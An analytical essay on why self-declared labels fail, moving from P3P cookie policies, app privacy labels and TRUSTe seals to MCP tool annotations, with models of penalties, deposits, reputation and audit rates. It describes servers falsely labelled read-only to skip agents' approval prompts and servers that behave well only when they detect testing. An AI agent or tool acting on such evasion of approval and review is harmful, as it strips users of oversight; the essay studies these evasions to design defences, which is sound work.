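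Leon and colleagues conclude that most of the errors came from administrators who wanted to stop the browser from blocking their cookies and didn't consider whether the codes were accurate. Some may not have wanted to track anyone. Internet Explorer treated a page shown inside a frame as third-party even when it came from the same server, which could make a site lose track of a visitor's session. Microsoft's support site recommended a three-code policy as a workaround, although the policy was invalid under the standard. The researchers found 2,756 copies of it, about a quarter of the faulty policies. Someone who pasted it in probably wanted a working website, and the misleading privacy statement was a side effect. The developer who tried one annotation after another to stop ChatGPT's prompts had a similar motive.

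Other errors were typing mistakes or came from companies that hosted many sites. Six domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies. But some discrepancies were convenient for the site. Hulu's codes included NID, but its written privacy policy described linking cookies to personally identifiable information.

### Lawsuits, a public quarrel and an optional check

A false P3P policy was supposed to have legal consequences. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, wrote in a 1999 book that a company that broke a privacy promise had acted fraudulently and that software could not solve the problem (quoted in Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation*, 2013). Regulators from several countries agreed in 2002 that consumers could be expected to rely on a P3P policy. But according to Leon and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had not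 acted against any machine-readable policy by 2010.

Shortly after the study came out, a group of consumers sued Amazon, alleging that its "gibberish" policy had tricked their browsers into accepting cookies. In November 2011 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington dismissed their complaint because they had not alleged any plausible harm, but let them refile, according to its *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*. The judge also doubted that Amazon had been deceptive, since its written privacy notice disclosed the cookies. He later refused to throw out the case completely, according to the Benton Institute's *Judge Rejects Amazon's Bid To Dismiss Privacy Lawsuit*, and the two sides settled in November 2012, according to Law360's *Del Vecchio et al v. Amazon.com, Inc*.

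In February 2012, Microsoft publicly accused Google of getting around Internet Explorer's privacy settings, as Engadget's *Microsoft finds Google bypassed Internet Explorer's privacy settings too* (2012) reported. Google's sites sent a policy that began with the words "This is not a P3P policy!" and linked to an explanation. A person would have understood this, but the browser ignored the unknown words and treated the cookie as one not used for tracking.

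Rachel Whetstone, a senior vice president at Google, answered that websites could not practically comply with this "self-declaration" protocol while offering modern features (*Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*). MarTech's news report *Google* criticised Microsoft for using unverified statements as a security check and Google for bypassing privacy settings in another browser, Safari.

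Internet Explorer 10 and 11 had an option to reject policies with non-existent codes, but users had to find it and switch it on. It would have stopped HONK but not the well-formed policy from the blog post. Leon and colleagues had predicted this limit. They expected automatic checks to reduce the errors they targeted, but perhaps to increase errors that software cannot easily detect.

Accuracy showed no sign of improving while P3P was in use. Leon and colleagues cite a 2003 study that found technical errors in about a third of full policies, the longer files that compact policies summarise. A later study found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies, although the two may have counted differently. Microsoft removed P3P from Internet Explorer 11 on Windows 10 and never built it into its next browser, Edge. In *Cookie Controls, Revisited*, Lawrence (2018) blames major sites for making fraudulent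 statements and regulators for failing to act. He had worked on Internet Explorer's cookie controls, so he may have been less inclined to blame the browser for accepting the statements.

### App labels: mistakes that usually flatter

Apple introduced privacy labels in its app store in 2020, and Google added a similar section to its Play store in 2022. Developers fill in a form about the data their app collects and why, and the store shows a summary to shoppers. According to *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), Apple does not validate the answers.

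A false app privacy label gains a developer less than a false P3P policy did. It may make the app look better to shoppers, but the phone doesn't give the app any extra access because of it. Even the effect on shoppers may be small, since a study reviewed in *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) found that the labels did little to help people manage their privacy.

The labels are nevertheless often wrong. *AVP-Inspect* (2026) compared the labels of apps for the Apple Vision Pro headset with the data the apps transmitted while running. In 1,127 cases, 63.1% of the violations it recorded, an app collected a type of data that its label did not mention, most often diagnostic data, usage information or device identifiers. In other cases, an app collected data that its label explicitly said it did not collect. These false denials were much less common when the developers' own code collected the data than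 when ready-made components from other companies did. Developers seem to know what their own code does but do not always know what those components do.

Other evidence points to error. *Disclosure Divergence* describes earlier research that found Google Play developers declaring too much data collection as well as too little. A developer who wants to look good has no reason to declare collection that the app doesn't do. Other researchers who watched developers fill in Apple's form found that many misunderstood its terms or weren't sure what to declare. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a study that traces Android errors to Google's abstract definitions and to a lack of tools for spotting data collected through the operating system.

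Many of the mistakes favour the developer, which confusion does not fully explain. *Lalaine* (2022) found 1,628 Apple apps whose labels gave the wrong purpose for the data they collected. Lifestyle apps tended to declare data used for the developer's own advertising as necessary for the app to function, a purpose users mind less. *Lalaine* suggests that developers carelessly count most data collection as part of the app's functions. That may well be true, but developers also have little reason to look for mistakes that make their apps look better.

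*Honesty is the Best Policy* found that 97% of the apps labelled as collecting no data had privacy policies that described some collection. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a privacy policy usually covers everything a developer offers, including its website. Measuring what an app transmits avoids that difficulty, but doesn't show whether the developer lied or made a mistake.

Detecting inaccurate labels has had modest results. *Honesty is the Best Policy* went to Apple before publication and called for better guidance and education for developers. Three years later, *AVP-Inspect* still found undeclared data collection on one of Apple's newer devices. The audits cover different apps and count different faults, so they can't show whether labels became more or less accurate over that time.

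### Seals that the worst sites wanted most

Some websites paid a company to vouch for them. TRUSTe, the best known of these companies, charged up to $7,999 a year for a privacy seal to display on a site. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves. One TRUSTe customer reported more registrations after displaying the seal, and research that Edelman cites found that merchants with seals on price-comparison sites could charge more without losing customers.

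To find out whether certified sites deserved this trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its system gave each web form an email address used nowhere else, so any junk mail sent to that address could be traced to the form. It also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. The table compares about half a million of the most visited sites.

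| Sites | Number | Share that failed SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Visitors should have trusted a site less if it had the seal, because about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites had one, compared with 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites. The gap remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests. One certified company made advertising software known to install itself without consent. A test email address given to another certified company, Maxmoolah, received 485 emails a week.

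Edelman served on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's tests measured spam and unwanted software, not compliance with TRUSTe's rules, so a site could follow every rule and still fail. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that all certified sites had to make changes first. In his reply, Edelman (2006) accepted that two of the four companies he had named no longer held seals.

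BBBOnLine, run by an association of local business bureaus, evaluated applicants in more detail. The sites it certified did better, but only three of the 287 failed, too few for the difference from uncertified sites to be statistically significant. The closer review was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals when Edelman wrote, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

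TRUSTe had revoked only two seals in ten years, and it did not require any member to make a change in response to the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003. Its income came from the companies it certified, which gave it little reason to be stricter. The group of sites it certified became worse over time. Of those with a seal in January 2000, 1.8% failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, compared with 3.4% of those with one in January 2006. Edelman had no test results from the earlier years, so the increase reflects which sites joined and left, not how each site's behaviour changed.

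Sites with a TRUSTe seal were no more likely than sites overall to have an error-free compact P3P policy. In Leon and colleagues' study, 391 TRUSTe-certified sites had compact policies, and 134 of these policies (34%) contained errors, the same percentage as for all sites.

The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe rather than the sites it had certified. TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but, according to FTC (2015), failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had misrepresented itself as a non-profit organisation.

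Under a settlement announced in November 2014, TRUSTe paid $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014). That is less than $200 for each missed review. The settlement also barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to tell the FTC every year how it reviewed children's sites (EPIC, *FTC Fines TRUSTe, Privacy Certification Company*, 2014). Edelman's figures end before the settlement, so they can't show whether certified sites became more trustworthy afterwards.

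### What carries over to tool annotations

Of these cases, P3P is the most like tool annotations, because in both a program grants permission based on the author's own statement. False statements can also spread through copying in both. Thousands of administrators copied a few strings of P3P codes from support pages and blogs, and an MCP server template can put the same annotations on thousands of tools.

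But a tool is usually penalised less than a website was for declaring nothing. Internet Explorer rejected a third-party cookie that came without a policy, and the site could lose a function it needed. A tool without annotations still runs once the user approves the call. A false annotation therefore usually just removes an approval step, whereas a false P3P policy could keep part of a site working. The difference disappears when an agent runs with nobody present to approve calls. In Yao and colleagues' test, Codex CLI rejected the destructive call under those conditions, so an author whose customers run agents overnight would have more to gain from a false annotation.

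False annotations may also be harder to spot in MCP than in P3P. P3P policies used so many codes that a program could find contradictions and omissions in a third of the policies. MCP's four true-or-false hints leave little room for typing mistakes or contradictions. A tool can still be marked both read-only and destructive, which is contradictory, but if an author marks a file-deleting tool as read-only and non-destructive, the annotations alone don't reveal the error.

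Amazon, Facebook and Google sent meaningless P3P policies even though they were easy to identify and had a lot to lose. Many tool authors are much harder to find, since anyone can publish a server in the official registry. A company that sells a connector to its own product is as identifiable as Amazon was, but the P3P cases suggest that knowing who made a false statement achieves little if nobody acts on it.

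A victim of a false tool annotation might have a stronger legal case, however. The plaintiffs in the Amazon case could not show how the cookies had harmed them, while a customer whose files were deleted by a "read-only" tool could point to the missing files. A leak of private data would be closer to the cookie case, because the harm would be harder to show. The vendor could argue in its defence that the MCP specification describes annotations as hints and warns clients not to trust them, whereas the P3P standard required sites to make their compact policies in good faith.

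*AVP-Inspect* could record what apps sent because they ran on a device the researchers controlled. A locally installed MCP server also runs on a device the tester controls. A remote server is more like a website with a P3P policy, whose visitors could see the cookie but not what the company did with the data. SiteAdvisor's single-use email addresses partly solved this problem for spam. A tester could likewise give a remote tool an address or password used nowhere else and see whether anyone uses it, though this would miss any data the server's operator kept but never used.

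Tool authors who build on another company's service have the same difficulty with other people's code that the app developers had. The label audits suggest that these authors will make more mistakes about the parts they didn't write, and a host can't tell from the annotation which parts those are.

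## When does a penalty keep a server truthful?

A server's author can label a file-deleting tool read-only in a few seconds. If the author gains from the false label, only the prospect of losing something can make honesty the better choice. How large that loss must be depends on how often someone discovers such lies.

Let g be the author's gain from a false label, p the detection probability and F the penalty. Suppose that detection also cancels the gain, for example because the directory withholds the extra income. An author who lies then keeps g with probability 1 − p and loses F with probability p. Honesty brings neither, so it pays when

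pF > (1 − p)g, and therefore when F > g(1 − p)/p.

At a detection probability of 5%, F must exceed 19 times g.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain | Largest gain that a $1,000 penalty deters |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | $10 |
| 5% | 19 | $53 |
| 10% | 9 | $111 |
| 25% | 3 | $333 |
| 50% | 1 | $1,000 |

Some liars keep the gain even after detection. For example, a thief who has copied a password still has it after the directory removes the tool. The penalty must then exceed g/p, which is 20 times the gain if the chance of detection is 5% and twice the gain if it is 50%.

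A host doesn't need to deter every liar. In the running example, it can rely on labels if fewer than about 18% of unsafe tools carry a false one. Suppose developers of unsafe tools would gain between $0 and $1,000 from lying, with every amount equally likely. At a 5% detection probability, a penalty of $16,000 deters those who would gain less than $842. About 16% still lie, which is low enough for the host to trust the labels. But the remaining liars are the ones with the most to gain. If they also do the most harm, the 18% limit is too high, because it assumes that every unsafe tool does the same damage.

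### When lying is costly but possible

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases between cheap talk, where lying has no direct cost, and verifiable disclosure, where lying is impossible. Kartik lists three sources of lying costs: audits that lead to penalties, the work of falsifying evidence, and people's dislike of lying. Falsifying a tool annotation takes almost no work.

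The model extends Crawford and Sobel's game with a penalty that grows with the size of the lie. As in the earlier version, a tool deserves autonomy t between 0 and 1, and the server's ideal level is t + b. Claiming a value m adds k(m − t)² to the server's loss, where k sets how severe the penalty is.

Suppose the host expects every claim to be too high by x and subtracts x. If the server raises its claim by a tiny amount e, it gets e more autonomy. That reduces its loss from having too little autonomy by about 2be and increases its penalty for lying by about 2kxe. These changes are equal when x = b/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 1, servers exaggerate by 0.05, and somewhat less near the bottom of the scale. The host corrects for this and learns t exactly.

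The server gains nothing by exaggerating, but it can't stop. If it claimed exactly 0.5, it would get 0.45, because the host would still subtract 0.05. Kartik compares this waste to students paying for education that teaches them nothing useful.

Servers near the top of the scale have little scope to exaggerate because no claim can exceed 1. With these numbers, every tool that deserves more than about 0.93 claims 1, and the host grants all of them about 0.97. The host's loss is 0.03% of what it would be with no information, compared with 19% under cheap talk. If the penalty for lying is only a tenth as large, the host can recover the exact value only for tools below about 0.55, and its loss is about 4%. Kartik shows that some pooling at the top remains however large the penalty is, although it shrinks towards nothing as the penalty grows.

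An annotation has only two values, so an author can't exaggerate slightly and a host can't correct for the exaggeration. "Read-only" is the highest claim available, so honest and dishonest authors end up making the same claim. A moderate penalty for lying is therefore much more useful for a claim on a scale, such as how many records a tool can process, than for an annotation. It helps with an annotation only if it deters enough authors from lying at all.

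### Credentials that are expensive to fake

A registry could require authors to obtain a credential before they make a claim, instead of punishing false claims afterwards. Mittal's second theorem gives the condition for a credential to separate good servers from bad ones. The credential must cost a good server no more than it gains from being recognised as good, and must cost a bad server more than that gain.

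With Mittal's success rates of 92% for good servers and 55% for bad ones, and income again equal to expected reliability, a server earns 0.37 more if callers believe it is good. If a credential costs good servers 0.10 and bad ones more than 0.37, only good servers will get it, so callers can tell the two apart. The credential also restores the incentive to become good, as long as the improvement costs less than 0.27, which is the 0.37 premium minus the 0.10 cost of the credential.

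The idea comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Employers can't see ability, but a degree can reveal it if able people find studying easier, even if the course teaches nothing useful at work. A flat registration fee can't separate the two kinds of server in this way, because it is the same for both. Both would pay 0.20 to gain 0.37, and neither would pay 0.40.

In Mittal's simulation, the share of servers making false claims fell from a majority to almost none as the cost of faking the credential rose above the gain from lying.

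Test tasks with known answers can separate servers by competence but are much worse at separating them by safety. A tool that can't read scanned pages has trouble passing a test on scanned pages, but a tool that secretly copies users' requests can pass as easily as an honest one. The theorem's condition fails in the second case because the test is almost equally hard for both tools.

A penalty can make a false label more expensive than a true one. Suppose an author must deposit $10,000 to label a tool read-only, and loses it if the label turns out to be false. An honest author gives up only the interest on the money. If the chance of detection is 5%, a dishonest author also expects to lose $500. Both deposit the same amount at the start, but the dishonest author expects to lose more, much as a less able student has to work harder for the same degree.

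### Reputation as something to lose

No registry has to collect a fine if customers leave a server they have caught lying. Suppose a server earns v in every period in which customers trust it, and values income one period later at a fraction d of income now. Its future income is worth

dv + d²v + d³v + … = v × d/(1 − d).

Suppose a lie brings a server a one-time gain G, which it keeps even if caught, and detection ends all its future income. If p is the probability of detection, v is the server's income per period and d is its discount factor, the server has no incentive to lie when G is at most p × v × d/(1 − d). At d = 0.9, future income is worth 9v, so a 5% chance of detection deters lies that gain up to 0.45v, and a 50% chance deters lies that gain up to 4.5v.

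A vendor that honestly earns $10,000 a month could therefore resist a one-time gain of $4,500 if the chance of detection is 5%. Avoiding approval prompts is usually worth much less than that. If a false readOnlyHint would add $500 in a month, and the vendor would forfeit that money if caught, a detection probability of 0.6% is enough to keep it honest. Even a very small chance of discovery strongly deters an established business with satisfied customers.

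Mittal says that reputation can also stop bad servers from passing themselves off as good, because servers that are caught lose the premium they would have earned later. In the example, the premium is 0.37 per period, and at d = 0.9 the expected loss exceeds the gain when the probability of detection is above one in nine.

But a bad server has that premium only because it lies. If it told the truth, callers would expect 55% reliability and it would earn 0.55. By lying, it earns 0.92 until someone finds out and 0.55 after that. It never earns less than it would by being honest, so this kind of reputation doesn't deter it, however likely detection is. Mittal's argument works for servers that would earn the premium honestly or could improve enough to do so.

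Exclusion is a stronger threat than disbelief. Suppose callers stop using a proven liar altogether instead of treating it as an ordinary bad server. Honesty is then worth 0.55/(1 − 0.9) = 5.5 to a bad server, while lying is worth

0.92 / (1 − 0.9(1 − p)).

At a detection probability of 5%, lying is worth 6.3, which is still more than honesty. Above about 7.5%, honesty is worth more. If excluded, the bad server now loses the modest income it could have earned honestly. A tool built only to steal data has no honest income to lose, so exclusion doesn't deter its author either.

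### Using up a good name

A long record of accurate labels may come from an honest author or from someone waiting for a better opportunity to deceive. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this uncertainty about motives. In the model, people become credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, but they sometimes benefit from exploiting the trust they have earned.

Under the reputation formula with d = 0.9 and p = 5%, the risk of losing a server's earnings of $1,000 a month deters its author from lying for a one-time gain of up to $450. The author may label every tool correctly for two years and still lie on the day a customer connects a database worth $50,000 to a thief. The clean record is evidence of how the author behaves when a lie would gain less than $450, but it is weak evidence of how they would behave with $50,000 at stake. A host that relies on reputation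 should therefore limit what a trusted label allows, for example by keeping the prompt for tools that can reach valuable data.

An author's patience can also change, since someone who plans to sell or abandon a project cares less about its future income. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the future is worth v instead of 9v, and at 5% the penalty keeps the server truthful only if lying would gain less than 0.05v, or $50 in this example. The host can't detect this change from the server's name or clean record, because both stay the same.

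### Starting again under another name

Everything so far assumes that a punished author can't come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (1999), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, study communities in which anyone can take a new name for free. Players meet in random pairs, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. Everyone can look up what a player has done under their current name, but no one can tell a player who has changed names from a newcomer.

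One way to keep people honest is to make newcomers accept bad treatment for a while, so that established players have something to lose by changing their name. Friedman and Resnick give the example of people who traded playing cards by post, where the partner without a reputation had to send their card first.

The dues also fall on newcomers who have done nothing wrong, and the paper proves that this loss is almost unavoidable. In a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than distrusting newcomers. If 10% of players leave and are replaced in each round, the loss is about 5% of the value of full cooperation. Treating newcomers well and punishing everyone whenever anyone cheats would avoid the dues, but in a large group one mistake would ruin cooperation for everyone.

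Removal can never cost a tool author more than returning under a new name. If returning takes an hour of the author's time, worth $20, then removal is a $20 penalty, however valuable the old name was. At a 5% detection probability, that deters gains of up to about $1. A host could raise the cost of returning by asking the user to approve every call to a new server for its first three months, regardless of its annotations. If these prompts cost the author $500 a month, returning costs $1,500 and removal deters gains of up to $79, but honest newcomers would also have to pay the $1,500.

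According to Model Context Protocol, publishers in the official MCP registry must prove that they control the name they publish under, through a GitHub account, a domain or a web server. This stops one publisher from impersonating another, but does much less to stop a removed publisher from returning with a new account or domain.

Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise between real names and disposable ones. A trusted intermediary would check each person's identity and issue one permanent pseudonym per person for each community. Blind signatures, a cryptographic technique, let the intermediary certify the pseudonym without learning who uses it. A hobbyist could then publish tools anonymously, but lying would ruin the reputation of the only pseudonym they could get in that community. Someone could still borrow a friend's identity, but would need a different willing friend each time.

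### What registries and directories impose now

The official registry's penalties barely cover false annotations. Under the MCP Registry's moderation policy, the maintainers remove only illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, and users should assume "minimal-to-no moderation". Spam includes a server whose description is full of marketing copy unrelated to what its code does. But the maintainers won't remove a server for being buggy or insecure, and the policy doesn't mention annotations. They usually mark a removed server as deleted but leave its entry readable, so a directory that copies the registry is responsible for acting on the change.

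The MCP Registry (2025) terms of service forbid developers from submitting data intended to confuse or mislead others. This rule could cover a dishonest registry entry. Whether it covers annotations is less clear, because the registry stores no tool definitions and the server sends its annotations directly to the host. The terms set no fine and do not guarantee users that any entry is accurate.

Companies that run their own directories ask for more. Anthropic (2026) requires descriptions to match precisely what a tool does, and requires developers to provide the applicable annotations and verified contact information. OpenAI tells developers that incorrect or missing labels are a common reason for rejection. *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, quotes a rejection notice that said some annotations didn't appear to match the tools' behaviour and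 asked for a justification of each. The notice also required the developer's name to match a verified identity, which makes it harder to return under another identity.

In Anthropic's directory, server authors have a reason to lie. According to Anthropic's submission checklist, read-only tools can run without a confirmation for each call, while destructive tools always prompt. An automatic scan checks each submission, and the server is then listed by default as a "Community" connector. Reviewers functionally test every tool only in the slower review for the "Verified" label, and Anthropic decides which servers get that review. Tools run the same way under either label, so a read-only hint can remove the prompt on a Community connector just as it does on a Verified one.

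Rejections also penalize missing annotations more reliably than false ones. Missing annotations accounted for 30% of rejections, according to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, a help page from earlier in 2026. A program can detect a missing annotation immediately. An author who forgot the annotations can pass that check by marking every tool read-only. If the host follows MCP's defaults, this is worse for users than leaving the annotations blank.

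A rejected author can usually correct the label and resubmit, so rejection mostly just causes a delay. Removal after publication is a larger penalty, and the directory terms allow Anthropic to remove any software at any time and for any reason. For the vendor earning $10,000 a month, losing all that income would be a penalty of $90,000 in present value. For a new account with no customers, the penalty is about the cost of opening another account. Removal therefore works best on established vendors, who already have good reasons to be accurate.

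### Contracts, consumer law and deposits

The same terms contain a penalty that could be much larger. Developers warrant that the information they give Anthropic is accurate and up to date, and agree to cover any claims or damages arising from their software. A solvent company that mislabels a tool could have to pay for all the resulting harm. But the warranty is a promise to Anthropic, so a user who loses files has no obvious claim of their own under it, and Anthropic has no obligation to monitor the software.

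Consumer law can apply even without such a contract. In the United States, the FTC might consider a paid connector deceptive if it is labeled read-only but deletes files. This protection is weaker when the customer is a business or the tool is free. Regulators also rarely acted on false P3P policies. Consumer law does little to deter an author abroad who publishes under an invented name.

Neither route works if the author has no money. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Someone who can't pay for all the harm they might cause has too little reason to be careful. An author with $1,000 can lose no more than $1,000, even if the fine is $1 million. At a 5% detection probability, a false label is still profitable if it is worth more than $53 to that author. Raising the fine doesn't change this, but more frequent detection would help, and so would making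 the label worth less, for example by letting it remove the prompt only for calls that can do little damage.

A deposit solves part of this problem because the author pays before publishing, and part of the identity problem because every new name needs a new deposit. Neither the registry's terms nor Anthropic's directory terms require a deposit. At a 5% detection probability, it would take a deposit of more than $9,500 to deter the vendor who would gain $500 from a false label. A company could afford that, but most hobbyists would stop publishing in the directory.

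Friedman and Resnick make a similar point about entry fees. In their example, rich players care about a dollar only a hundredth as much as poor players do. Deterring a rich player from cheating once and re-entering takes a fee of more than 100 units, while a poor player can expect to gain at most 10 units from the whole game. A fee high enough to deter the rich players would therefore exclude the poor ones. A deposit burdens honest authors less than a fee because they get it back, but they still need the money up front.

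Deposits also need someone to decide whether a label was false, which is why Friedman and Resnick consider them harder to run than fees. If the directory keeps forfeited deposits, it profits from strict rulings. Paying the money to the harmed user removes that incentive but gives users a reason to make false complaints. Mittal suggests that reviewers post deposits too, which would go to a harmed caller if repeating the test shows that the reviewer inflated the result.

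### Penalties that silence careful authors

A large penalty can also frighten authors who mean to tell the truth. Suppose a hobbyist is 90% sure that a tool meets the definition of read-only, and the label is worth $20 because users see fewer prompts. If the detection probability is 5% and the penalty for a false label is $10,000, the author expects to lose

0.1 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $50.

The careful hobbyist leaves the label out. The same penalty only just deters the vendor who would gain $500 by lying, because the expected penalty is $500 (5% of $10,000) and the expected gain is $475. A single penalty large enough to deter big vendors is therefore too large for small authors with honest doubts.

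This weakens the labels that remain. If half of the safe tools lose their label, the 18% limit again falls to 9%. The registry then has to deter more liars, and if it raises the penalty to do so, still more of the careful authors drop their labels.

Setting the penalty at 20 times each author's gain would avoid this. The hobbyist would face a penalty of $400 and an expected loss of $2 from an honest mistake, so the label would be worth having. A deliberate lie would still cost slightly more than it brought in. A directory could estimate an ordinary author's gain from the number of calls, but this would badly underestimate what an attacker could gain from a single call.

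Forgiving anyone who corrects a label promptly would also reassure careful authors, but a liar could then label every tool read-only and correct only the ones a reviewer questions. Forgiving only the first offence would work better, provided that authors can't start again under a new name.

Reviewers can be wrong as well, and the definitions leave room for disagreement. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, a developer had received the same rejection twice and wasn't sure how to annotate a tool that produces a checkout link. Another forum user advised marking it read-only because it creates and changes no data, but a reviewer might reasonably decide that a new link to a payment page is a change. Software can fail too. *MCP submission blocked* reports that OpenAI's form kept demanding three hints that the server had already set. A rejection delays such developers, but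 a forfeited deposit would cost them money for a mistake they may not have made.

Careful authors can't always respond to a penalty by leaving out annotations. In a directory that rejects tools without them, the cautious choice is to mark a tool as destructive when unsure, and users then have to approve every call to a tool that is probably harmless.

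## How much checking is enough?

A penalty deters false labels only if someone catches some of them, and checking costs money. A reviewer might need a day to read a server's code and try its tools, and a directory would have to pay for that again after every update. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how little checking is enough, mostly for borrowers, taxpayers and policyholders.

### Checking one claim in twenty

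In 1979 Robert Townsend studied loans where only the borrower knows how well the business has done, and the lender must pay for an inspection to find out. In the contract he derived, the borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender inspects the books only if the borrower claims to be unable to pay it. The lender therefore checks only the claim that would save the borrower money. By the same reasoning, a directory can take an author's word that a tool is destructive and spend its whole budget checking tools labeled "safe".

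Townsend's lender inspects every borrower who claims to be unable to pay. He noted that random inspection might do better, and in 1989 Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed that it generally does, because certain inspection deters more than it has to. Suppose an author would gain g from a false label and lose a deposit F if caught, and a review always finds the lie. If the directory reviews a share a of labelled tools, the author is indifferent to lying when

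(1 − a)g = aF, and therefore a = g / (g + F).

This is the earlier penalty condition, solved for the audit rate. For a vendor who would gain $500 by lying and has deposited $9,500, the break-even rate is 5%. If each review costs $200 and 900 tools carry the label, reviewing them all costs $180,000. Reviewing 5% of them costs $9,000, and a rate slightly above 5% deters the same lie.

Mookherjee and Png also concluded that an honest person should be better off if audited than if not, since a liar can never collect a benefit that depends on passing. Suppose the label is worth $250 at once and another $250 only after the tool passes a review. A false label then gains its author only $250. For an author who can lose no more than $1,000, the necessary review rate falls from a third to a fifth. However, honest authors must wait for a review to get the full benefit.

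### An auditor with nothing to find

The directory also decides whether to keep reviewing. Game theorists call this an inspection game, a model they developed in the 1960s to study arms control.

Suppose a review takes as much effort as 4,900 approval prompts and serves 10,000 hosts, which works out to 0.49 prompts per host. In the running example, asking the user is a loss of 1 and running an unsafe tool is a loss of 50. Finding a false label therefore saves each host 49, because the host asks the user instead of running the tool. If a share x of the labelled tools is unsafe, a review saves each host 49x on average, so it is worthwhile only when x is above 1%.

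If every author is honest, reviews find nothing and the directory saves money by stopping them. Authors of unsafe tools then gain by lying. Once enough of them lie, reviews are worth their cost again, and the directory resumes reviewing everything, which makes lying unprofitable. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the directory reviews 5% of labelled tools and 1% of labelled tools are unsafe, or about 9 false labels alongside 900 true ones.

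Raising the penalty doesn't reduce lying in this equilibrium. If the deposit doubles to $19,000, the directory needs to review only 2.6% of the tools to keep authors indifferent between lying and labelling honestly, and the share of false labels stays at 1%. That share depends on how much a review costs the directory and how much it saves. If the cost of a review more than doubled, over 2% of labelled tools would be unsafe, and hosts should ignore the label.

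If a directory could commit to reviewing slightly more than one tool in twenty, whatever it found, it would face no false labels and spend about 0.025 per labelled tool for each host. Without that commitment, the loss is 0.49, whether the directory pays to review everything or hosts bear the harm from false labels. Commitment therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 20, but it is hard to sustain because after two years of clean reviews the budget looks like waste. The directory could pay an outside reviewer in advance and choose the tools by a public random draw, so that anyone could see if a required review was skipped.

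### How many test calls?

The example so far assumes that a review always finds the lie. If reviews find only half of the lies, the directory has to review twice as many tools to deter the vendor. If they find fewer than one in twenty, even reviewing every tool would not deter the vendor in the example.

For test calls, the chance of finding a fault is easy to calculate. Suppose a tool misbehaves in 1% of calls, at random, and the tester notices whenever it does. Each call is clean with probability 0.99, so n calls in a row are all clean with probability 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 0.05:

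0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.07.

The tester needs 299 calls. A good shortcut is to divide 3 by the rate of misbehaviour.

| Share of calls in which the tool misbehaves | Calls for a 95% chance of seeing it | Calls for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

A host may need fewer calls than this. In the running example, it can run a tool without asking once the chance that the tool is unsafe falls from 10% to below 2%. An unsafe tool that passes the test does the same damage as one with a false label, so again at most 18 in 100 unsafe tools can be allowed to pass. If every unsafe tool misbehaves in 1% of calls, 169 clean calls are enough. If an unsafe call does harm of 500 instead of 50, the host needs 400 clean calls.

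These figures assume that a test call is as likely to go wrong as a real one. If a server can tell the two apart and behaves well under test, the chance of a clean test call is 1 instead of 0.99, and no number of test calls will expose it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised laboratory emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road. Tool testers can likewise make their calls harder to recognise by using ordinary accounts and realistic requests, and by testing at unannounced times.

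A test also can't detect faults in code that the author installs afterwards. Suppose an update halfway through the year makes a tool misbehave in 1% of calls. A tester who makes all 299 calls in January will miss the fault. If the calls are spread randomly over the year, about 150 come after the update, giving a 78% chance of revealing it.

A directory might save money by rechecking only the servers that change most often. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tested this idea on 89 days of the official registry's history. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would have caught only about a fifth of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, because few servers had changed before. Roughly half of the servers that changed their descriptions were new arrivals,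 which a ranking by past changes can't include.

Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes, plus a periodic sweep of the whole registry. That would mean about 39 rechecks a day for roughly 19,000 servers. A directory could recheck annotations the same way, though this would miss changes to a remote server's code.

### Code, calls and records

Code review, test calls and records of real use fail in different places.

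| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Dangerous code that no test has triggered | Differences between the code under review and the program that runs |
| Test calls | Visible faults in the running server | Rare faults, and anything the server does only for real users |
| Platform records | What real users receive, call after call | Effects the platform can't observe, and tools too new to have a record |

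The weakness of code review matters most for remote servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) warns that servers in production may differ substantially from what the registry shows. Its researchers tested 414 servers live on the internet, and 68 of the vulnerabilities they found received GitHub security advisories.

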